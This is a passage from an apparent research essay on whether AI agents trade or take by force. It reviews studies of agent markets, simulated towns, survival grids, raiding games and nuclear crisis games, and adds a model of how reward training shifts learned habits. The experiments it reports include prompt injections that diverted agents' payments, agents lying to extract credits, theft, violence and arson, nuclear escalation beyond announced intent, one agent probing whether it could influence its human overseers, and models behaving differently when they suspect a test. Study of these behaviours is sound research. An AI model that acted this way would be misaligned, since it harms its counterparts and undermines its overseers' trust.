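The models in this study are now old, but their agreement is good evidence that models absorb the basic human rule about helping. The evidence covers only judgement, though, and a model gives up nothing by calling somebody bad, whereas Byrnes's point was that people punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Judging by Affonso's results, models that nearly all condemn people who refuse to help can still differ a great deal in how often they cooperate themselves.

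### Claude at the office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes bargaining that is much harder to mistake for a textbook exercise. In a week-long market at the company's San Francisco office, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the office messaging system. Humans could not step in or approve deals once the agents had started.

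The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them. Employees rated the fairness of the deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 favours neither side. Almost half said they would pay for such a service. The employees were volunteers who work for the company that makes Claude, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

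Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people and goods, without telling the employees how the markets differed. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

The weaker agents got worse deals. An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it for the same owner to the same buyer for $38.

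The employees did not notice the difference. They rated deals by both models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its results, so the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

Anthropic does not describe any agent that sought out weaker opponents to exploit. Like good human sales agents, the Opus agents seem to have tried to get the best price for their clients. But whatever norm of fairness they had did not lead them to give weaker bargainers the same prices as stronger ones. An AI that bought power from the town could likewise be completely honest and still pay too little, and the residents might never find out.

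Some agents said things that were untrue. One of them, while arranging for its employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy since moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online and had lost sight of being an AI. People make the same kind of excuse, usually with a small lie. Nobody lost anything in this case, but a buyer who relied on invented details about a bicycle might.

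The agents had no chance to break a bargain after making it. Employees handed over the goods, and Anthropic settled the payments afterwards with gift cards. The employees also had to go on working together, which gave them an ordinary human reason to keep their agents' promises.

### A market of invented restaurants

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used a larger market, but with imaginary customers and goods. In its main version, AI agents shopped for 100 customers, and other agents represented 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for suitable businesses, question their agents and pay for the cheapest offer that met every requirement. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer.

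Agents running on models such as GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned only the three best matches. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o, the smallest drop of any model.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and businesses that answered third almost never made a sale. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. The study shows that an AI can fail to get a good deal even when no one cheats it. But it compared the agents with an ideal shopper, not with people, so it doesn't show whether people accept first offers as readily.

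The researchers then had some businesses cheat. Some of the descriptions they wrote for these businesses claimed invented awards or falsely warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained prompt injections, which are text disguised as instructions to the AI that reads it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. According to Microsoft's own summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, prompt injections diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two smaller models to the dishonest business. Because the researchers wrote the lies themselves, the test doesn't show whether any of the agents would choose to deceive others.

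Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by their agents rather than to agents pursuing their own interests. But the market gave agents few opportunities to pursue such interests. A central system handled the payments, and businesses could not take the money and then refuse to deliver. Agents could get a meal only by paying for it, just as agents at Anthropic's office could get a bicycle only by buying one. Only experiments that also allow theft can show whether a model would rather trade.

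## What do models do when they can steal or fight?

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns in which AI agents could pay one another, but could also pick pockets, throw punches and set buildings on fire. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the towns.

### Five towns of ten agents

Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days. Agents constantly lost energy, had to spend credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero. Each started with three credits and could win more by describing its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. Agents could also ask neighbours for credits, or steal up to ten at a time.

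The prompt described theft as illegal and risky, and the victim always found out who the thief was. Agents could file complaints at a police station and vote to punish an offender or remove it from the town, but no penalty was automatic. The prompt also gave agents some encouragement to behave badly. Every agent needed influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to get it, though it added that physical violence was criminal. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

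In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on one model, a different one in each town. The fifth town mixed those four models. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own post about the experiment, and count successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. The counts of confirmed lies come from Akkil and colleagues, who had a model search the agents' actions for deception and then checked its findings against the towns' records.

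| Model running the agents | Crimes | Alive after 15 days | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 | 12 |

All of Grok's agents died within about four days, and all of GPT-5-mini's within seven. Crime alone does not explain these deaths, because Gemini's agents committed about 46 crimes a day, almost exactly the same rate as Grok's, and all survived. GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes but failed to do what they needed to stay alive. Agents that passive would probably commit few crimes whatever their norms, so their low crime rate is little evidence of what those norms were.

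Claude's town is much better evidence for the inheritance argument. Its agents survived all 15 days without a punch or theft. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a market for exchanging credits. The prompt encouraged agents to propose laws, and one agent's role was to design economic incentives, so not all of this was spontaneous. But agents in the other towns had the same instructions.

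But predation includes fraud, and Claude's town did less well by that measure. In the 18 confirmed cases, an agent that still had credits told others it had none, typically adding that it would shut down unless someone sent it one. A false plea to five neighbours counts as five lies, so there were only a handful of separate episodes. Claude's agents also lived much longer than Grok's, and the two towns had about the same number of confirmed lies per day. Still, the neighbours who sent credits gave away something they needed to stay alive.

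The agents were also bad at completing deals. In Grok's town, they made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but completed only one exchange, in which two agents voted for each other's proposals. No bribe succeeded in any of the five towns. Either the money never arrived, or the recipient returned it or didn't do what the briber wanted. An agent that promises payment and doesn't pay would be just as unreliable in legitimate trade, such as buying electricity.

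Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times and report one representative run of each. They say the general character of each town stayed the same from run to run, though the numbers changed. The gap between 0 and 683 crimes is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The exact totals are much less reliable, because the ten agents in a town influence one another. In Grok's town, one agent punched another on the first day, the victim hit back within a minute, and five agents had committed violations by the end of the day. A single punch could set off much of a town's crime. The researchers also chose cheaper models to save money, and the same developers' best models might have behaved differently.

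### The mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes there, while the company's post reports 352, and neither source explains the difference. Even in the same town, an agent's model did not determine how it behaved. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The third, Anchor, committed only three, although its role called for provoking conflict, including through physical confrontations.

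Only 24 of the 237 crimes were thefts. Most of the rest were acts of violence, which gained the attacker influence but none of the victim's property. Trade existed alongside force, much as it did in Rome. The mixed town also had the busiest economy, with agents voluntarily giving each other 4.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.8 in Claude's town and 1.4 in Gemini's.

Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the calmer majority restrained them. A simpler explanation is that a Grok agent in the mixed town had fewer neighbours who would hit back and start a feud. The three Grok agents there also had only three of the ten roles, so the comparison is not exact.

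When Emergence AI placed two Claude agents among other models, they committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. Another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in this setting, which suggests that a safe agent can pick up bad norms from its neighbours. That overstates what happened. Many people would do the same to a neighbour who kept burning their house down, so this looks more like retaliation than a new norm, though it does show that Kade's aversion to theft had a limit.

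### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents under much greater pressure. They placed two agents side by side on a grid with no food. Each started with 20 units of energy, used one per turn by staying still or two by moving, and died when it ran out. They told each agent in the prompt that it could share its energy with others, or kill them and take theirs. They did not give the agents a goal or say that killing was wrong.

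GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Some attackers were polite. One sent its victim the message, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials, even though this could shorten its survival.

Every rate in the study is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of them and each Gemini model in three. The attacks show that these models will sometimes kill another agent for its energy, but six trials would be too few to estimate how often.

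Masumori and Ikegami think models pick up self-preservation from human text, because people write about decisions in ways that reflect their need to survive. That would be a problem for the inheritance argument, because the same text would teach predation along with trade. But most of the models never attacked, although they presumably learned from similar text. Masumori and Ikegami also say that aggression appears in larger models, yet neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked.

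In longer simulations with up to 60 agents and plenty of food in some places, GPT-4o agents often shared energy but still attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents tended to attack more when they were sharing less. The agents could not make binding agreements, but they could send messages and return favours, so they had at least some alternative to killing each other.

### A game about producing and raiding

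In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players can produce goods or raid others for them. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents each begin with factories and an army, and play for up to 40 turns. Dirty factories and large armies use up a shared environment, and everyone loses if it runs out. An agent can win by eliminating all the others, but all agents that survive to the final turn win together.

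A raid succeeds if the attacker has the larger army. Both sides then lose as many army units as the defender had, and the attacker takes up to one factory for each unit it has left. An attacker with eight units that raids a neighbour with five loses five units and takes up to three factories. If the neighbour has only one unit, the attacker loses one and takes up to seven factories, so attackers can gain more by raiding weaker neighbours.

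In the first set of 96 games, agents who could see their neighbours' possessions attacked almost three times as often as agents who could not. In the bargaining model of war, better information helps prevent war only if the weaker side can offer a deal. The weaker side could not do so in this game, so attackers mostly used the information to choose targets.

Bhandary and colleagues then let agents announce whom they planned to attack next. Attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game. With 20 agents and 40 turns, there were at most 800 chances to attack, so agents used at least two in five of them. The environment ran out in 7% of games, down from 40%, but only 35% of agents survived, down from 65%. Announcements seem to have helped the group but harmed many of its members. The researchers ran many settings only once, so these averages are rough.

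About 44% of the announcements were false even when nobody had told the agents they could lie, and 65% were false when they had permission. Most of the false announcements were empty threats or named a different target from the one the agent then attacked. In at most about 2% of all announcements, an agent promised peace and then attacked. That figure doesn't show how often agents broke their promises of peace. If they made few such promises, they could have broken a large share of them.

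GPT-5-mini also ran the town that recorded only two crimes. Those agents died early, but the contrast is still large. The model almost never attacked in a town where violence was a crime, but it attacked hundreds of times in a game where raiding was an ordinary move. People do this too, and a polite neighbour may be ruthless at cards. The worry for the owners of a dam is that an AI might treat business as a game where raiding is allowed.

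### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. Every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do, then chose what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

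| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the games each model played, counting both sides when it played itself. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents.

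Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one in 329 turns, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma until the final round. Payne's scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

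Claude's minor actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but when it took much more serious actions, it usually went further than it had said it would. Payne sees this as a deliberate strategy of building trust in order to exploit it. Whether or not Claude planned it, an opponent who relied on its record in minor disputes would have underestimated how far it would go in serious ones. The town could make the same mistake if it judged an AI by whether it pays its monthly bills.

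In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They asked eight models what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the state faced a crisis or a war, and its options were to hold back, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

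Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together made up between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but it also recommended holding back most often, in 58% of its answers.

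Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the number of chances each model had to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. The actual figures in Payne's study were two to three times as high, so the number of turns explains only part of the gap. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating.

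The advice was not very consistent either. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. In about a quarter of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. Neither study tested people in the same situations, so neither can show whether models are more warlike than human leaders.

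### Could the models have made peace?

When a model fights because it has no good alternative, that doesn't show it prefers fighting to trade. The two starving agents had nothing to exchange, because each needed the only thing the other had. That experiment tests whether a model would kill to live a little longer, not whether it would buy electricity it could steal. In the raiding game, agents could live off their own factories, but Bhandary and colleagues don't describe a way to buy a factory from another agent.

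Payne's leaders could always back down, so it is informative that they never did. But in the choices Payne describes, leaders could concede different amounts but could not bargain for anything in return, and every game ended with a winner and a loser. Some scenarios also included a warning that the country would lose its allies if it backed down, and others included a warning to a rising power that its chance might not come again.

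Jensen and colleagues give the best evidence of how having more options might change models' answers. They repeated a small sample of their questions with the added option "None of the above", which let models write their own recommendation. In the arms control scenarios, where models had previously had to choose between cooperating and refusing, they took the new option in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

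In other words, the models proposed a deal. GLM and Gemini had refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of their original answers, which made them look hostile to agreements, but they might have accepted better terms in some of those cases. The sample is very small, and in the crisis scenarios models used the new option in only 12 of 64 answers. Across all the scenarios, experts could match most of the models' own proposals to one of the original options, so the wider choice did not lead every hawkish model to negotiate.

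Of the experiments that allowed force, Emergence World came closest to offering an AI the choice between buying a town's electricity and seizing the dam that supplies it. Its agents could earn credits, pay each other, pass laws and steal. But the victims were about as strong as the thieves and could hit back, so no agent had the chance to rob someone helpless.

### Playing a part

Language models are trained on many thrillers, war games and books on nuclear strategy, in which leaders seldom settle their disputes early. When a prompt describes two nuclear powers on the brink of war, a model may escalate the conflict because that is how such stories usually go. This would make models look more violent than they would be in an ordinary business dispute.

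In Payne's games, the prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. When Claude played that leader, it wrote on the first turn about using its unpredictable reputation to keep the other side guessing, before it had done anything to earn that reputation. Claude was playing the character in the prompt, much as Marks and colleagues' theory of personas would predict.

Jensen and colleagues' results also suggest that models imitate the state they advise. In otherwise identical crisis scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when the state was North Korea and in 10% when it was the United States. When the state was China, a quarter of the answers in one sample mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The advice reflects what the models have learned about how different governments tend to behave, and it is much weaker evidence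 of what a model would do when acting for itself.

But making a situation sound like a game does not always make models more violent. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to their prompt, GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% of trials to 17%. They take this as a sign that the attacks without it reflected a real survival instinct, since an agent has less reason to kill if it is only playing. But each condition had only six trials, and if the sentence had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without the sentence. The genre can therefore make a model more or less violent, and nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the violence.

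The violence is still a concern if the model is role-playing, because a real dispute over a dam would also read like a story about one. If an AI tends to act as the characters in such stories do, it may behave well through years of routine payments and then resort to force when negotiations turn hostile.

### Suspecting a test

Models often suspect they are being tested, and the effect depends on what they think the test is for. A model that believes researchers are judging its morals has reason to behave better than usual, which would make the results look too good. This doubt applies most to Claude's record of no crimes, but also to the restraint of newer Claude models in the replayed hacking test.

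A model may behave worse if it believes its victim is simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 often did, because it thinks nobody will get hurt. The victims were in fact simulated in the experiments with towns, grids and nuclear crises. The agents in Emergence World knew they were AIs in an artificial world, and one began testing whether its public posts could influence the humans running it. Gemini's 683 crimes may therefore overstate what it would do to people it believed were real.

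These two kinds of suspicion bias the results in opposite directions, and none of the experiments measured how common either was. Researchers could learn more by giving agents real work for real customers, with a chance to steal that looked like an ordinary part of the job. But they would have to intercept the stolen goods before a customer lost anything, and a model that noticed this safeguard would again have reason to think the theft had no real consequences.

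## What does further training do to cooperation learned from text?

Every model in those experiments had already been through post-training, so we can't tell whether a peaceful model got its habits from human text or from that later training. Training by reward is the most obvious threat to the third premise of the inheritance argument, that later training leaves the disposition to trade in place. For one common kind of reward training, we can calculate the size of the threat with a short formula.

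### How reward changes a habit

A developer who trains a language model for reward alone may end up with one that scores well but can no longer write coherent sentences. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let τ(a) be the probability that the model takes action a before this training, π(a) the probability afterwards, and u(a) the reward for the action. Training then looks for the π that maximises

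Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, and is zero if it hasn't moved. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for moving.

At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. That is true only if u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) comes to the same number for every action, and rearranging gives

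π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads this as Bayes's rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward reflects human preferences or an automatic check for correct answers, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

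Suppose an AI that needs electricity has learned from text to trade for it 95% of the time and to raid a dam 5% of the time. In further training, the AI receives a reward of 3 for a trade and 5 for a raid.

| λ | Share of raids after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 99% |

When λ is 1, for example, an unchanged model scores 3.10. A model that always raids scores 2.00, because it loses 3 points for changing so much. A model that raids 28% of the time gets the highest possible score, 3.28.

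The habit of trading acts like a bonus of λ log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9λ points, for every trade. The bonus is 5.9 points when λ is 2 and 1.5 when λ is 0.5. It acts like c, the aversion to theft in the earlier dam example, except that it shrinks as developers give more weight to reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a habit that survives training on small gains may not survive training on large ones.

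Training could make raiding common even if it started out very rare. If the original model raided once in a million times and λ were 0.1, the formula would raise raiding to 99.8%. Only an action with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, and a model that has read about sieges and frauds is unlikely to give them zero probability. In practice, though, a model might never try such a rare action during training, and so never be rewarded for it.

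Researchers have used the same formula to build programs that play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and conquest. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes high-λ players as staying close to a model of human play and low-λ players as choosing more "optimal" moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a program with λ at 0.1 scored 1.4 times as much as one that only imitated people, and predicted human moves about as accurately. Programs that learned only from reward predicted those moves poorly. So an AI can become more competent and stay human-like if its developers choose λ well. But human Diplomacy players also attack their neighbours, so a human-like program won't necessarily play peacefully.

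According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The length of training may therefore matter as much as λ. An AI rewarded for profits over months of training would resemble the bottom rows of the table more than the top ones if raids were profitable and nobody gave them lower scores.

### Seven families of models, before and after

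This suggests a simple account in which models learn to cooperate from human text and then gradually lose the habit when trained on reward. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of open models at three stages, as base models, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or rewards.

The resulting 21 models played seven games, including the public goods game and the donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each of three players could give up points to help the other two. Other games involved a shared resource that players could overuse, a task that needed only one volunteer, and a joint project that failed unless enough players took part. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt specified a 99% chance of another round and the goal of earning the most points in the long run. Players could see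 the last two rounds in one version of each game and the last forty in another.

Showing the models forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after preference or reward training. These averages cover the six games in which players chose only whether to cooperate. Cooperation fell in all seven model families at both later training stages, but rose slightly in five of the seven base models.

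A player with a longer record has more defections to hold against its partners. Liu and colleagues suggest that when one player stops cooperating, the others see this and stop too, and nobody starts again. People also tend to contribute less over time in repeated public goods games, partly because they give a little less than they see others give. A model that stops cooperating after its partners defect may therefore be behaving quite like a person.

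The later models also cooperated much less overall. With forty rounds visible, the average rates of cooperation were:

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Joint project | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Most of this fall came before any reward training, when the models had only imitated example answers. The same is true of the effect of a longer record. The step from 8 points to 11 is small given how much the families differ, so it could be due to chance. Reward training therefore can't have directly caused most of the change, though it might have done so indirectly if other models that had already been through it wrote some of the example answers.

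Fine-tuning may also have taught the models to take the instruction about points more seriously. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told models either that the current round was the last or that the game would probably continue. In the shared-resource game, the prospect of more rounds increased restraint by 6 percentage points in base models, 14 after supervised fine-tuning, and 25 after preference or reward training. Still, in the public goods and donation games, groups of models with further training earned fewer points than groups of base models because they cooperated less.

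### Did the base models have a norm to lose?

In the donation game, the base models cooperated about 54% of the time, whether every point a player gave up brought the others 2.4 points in total or only 1.1. Someone who cooperated in order to benefit others would presumably do so less often when the benefit was so much smaller.

The base models also varied widely around this average. Three donated between 89% and 100% of the time, two between 1% and 2% of the time, and the other two slightly less than half the time. The first five may have been biased toward one answer label, and the last two may have chosen more or less at random. The first five learned from much the same human text, so it is hard to believe that three of them learned generosity from it and two learned selfishness.

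The smallest base model, SmolLM2, cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five games in the table. But it claimed almost the minimum in the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum of money. If the claims match, both players get what they claimed, so they do best together by claiming a lot. If the claims differ, both receive the lower sum, but the player who claimed less also gets a bonus and the other loses a penalty. A habit of picking whichever option appears in a certain place could produce both SmolLM2's low claims and its cooperation in the other games, but a norm of cooperation would not. On average, post-training raised claims in the traveller's dilemma from about 40% of the way up the permitted range to more than 60%.

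Much of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from models learning to respond to the game. That would weaken the evidence against the third premise, but it would also weaken the evidence for the second, because if the base models never had the norm, they did not learn it from text. One family of base models did respond to the game, however, and its rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30% as volunteers had to give up more. The models tested are also very small by current standards, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and base models have not been trained to follow instructions. A larger base model might have norms that this kind of test fails to bring out.

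The families also changed in different directions. In the public goods game, DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, went from 99% cooperation to 36% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after reward training. Zephyr went from 48% to 54%, and then to 89% after training on preferences. A third family shows the reverse pattern, so these results don't establish that human preferences protect cooperation and automatic rewards destroy it.

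Liu and colleagues followed that family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. With forty rounds visible, the model's average cooperation across six games fell from 54% in the base model to 46% after supervised fine-tuning and 39% after reward training on human preferences. The next stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, such as a required format, and cooperation rose to 56%. It then stayed between 54% and 58% through three more stages, which rewarded mathematics, programming and code repair. The final model cooperated as often as the base model, though a longer record still reduced its cooperation more than it did the base model's. If an unrelated reward can raise cooperation by 17 percentage points, developers will find it hard to predict how their next stage of training will affect it.

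### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers usually train them to do this by rewarding correct solutions. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared them with similar models that answer at once. As in the earlier example, the public goods game had four players and a pool that doubled, but each player had to pay in everything or nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players could give the other 100 points, which also doubled. Each model made each choice 100 times and cooperated this often:

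| Models compared (without and with reasoning) | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on (Alibaba) | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on (Anthropic) | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

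The last two rows give a fairer comparison, because OpenAI's o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. Turning on thinking eliminated cooperation in Qwen but barely affected it in Claude, so reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation but doesn't always.

Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to reason in steps before it chose. Without any retraining, its contributions fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and with fifteen steps it contributed only 33% of the time. In one example, the reasoning ended with a step about maximising self-interest. An AI deciding whether to buy a town's electricity or seize the dam would presumably reason for much longer.

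People may also become less generous when they deliberate. The study takes its title from an experiment in which people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time, though later experiments have given mixed results. If deliberation does make people less generous, a model could have learned that from us as well. GPT-4o's quick answers were not typical of people anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time and o1 16%, so o1 was closer to the human rate of about 37%.

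In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado suggest that the quick generosity comes mainly from training on human feedback, because the text models first learn from contains all kinds of responses to such dilemmas. Liu and colleagues' results give this some support. When models made a single decision in the public goods game, those with preference or reward training cooperated about 9 percentage points more than those with only supervised fine-tuning. The difference disappeared when the models played 200 rounds with forty visible. Human raters mostly judge single answers, so their feedback may teach a model to sound generous without teaching it to keep cooperating when others don't.

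Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1, a reasoning model, earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more at first by free-riding, but GPT-4o then became less cooperative too. Most of the reasoning models were also less willing to pay to punish a partner who had given nothing in return. When a player took points from somebody else, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker 98% of the time and o1 did so 59% of the time. But reasoning made Claude and DeepSeek slightly more likely to punish in that case.

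In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each player chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2, though the o1-preview figure comes from a single run. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed between 9.3 and 12.6, and contributed more when it reasoned for longer, which doesn't fit a simple link between reasoning and selfishness.

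Even the generous models did not enforce cooperation as people do. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people in the earlier experiment did the opposite. Llama also contributed about as much as people did, yet it rarely cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas. Its behavior seems to depend heavily on the game's rules and wording, so neither result is a good guide to how it would treat the people of a town.

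All these models are old, and later work has confirmed only part of the pattern. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, also found that GPT-4o cooperates too readily and responds too little to incentives. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* also examines reasoning and free-riding, using a game in which players must contribute before anyone gets a return. But it compares a Qwen model with a Llama model, which differ in much more than their ability to reason.

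### Training a model to cooperate

Reward can also strengthen cooperation. Suppose the developers of the AI that needs electricity take 3 points off the reward for every raid, so that a raid earns 2 and a trade still earns 3. When λ is 1, training now reduces raiding from 5% to about 2%. Lowering λ to 0.5, which gives reward more weight, reduces it to 0.7%. The habit learned from text also helps, because a model that started out raiding half the time would still raid 27% of the time after the same training with λ at 1.

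Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, further trained Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat or another learning model. One version of the training penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Another rewarded it for the two players' combined score, which was 6 if both cooperated, 4 if only one did, and 2 if neither did. The second reward therefore always favoured cooperating, even with a defector, whereas the first let the model retaliate.

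The model learned to follow these moral rules, although its prompt asked it to get the highest score for itself. Moral rewards could also undo a selfish strategy that Tennant and colleagues had first trained into the model, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. These results are encouraging, but every game offered a choice between two labelled actions and showed the points for each outcome. An AI running a business would have to recognise without such labels that forging a title deed was a kind of defection.

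Lu and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning. They worked out how two characters from economic theory would play simple games, and trained copies of GPT-4o on the characters' reasoning and choices. *Homo economicus* cares only about its own payoff, while *homo moralis* also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Suppose *homo moralis* gives this second consideration a weight of k and expects its partner to cooperate in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is worth 5 in the actual game but 1 if everyone did it, which gives a weighted total of 5 − 4k. Cooperating is worth 3 in both cases, so *homo moralis* cooperates if k is at least 0.5.

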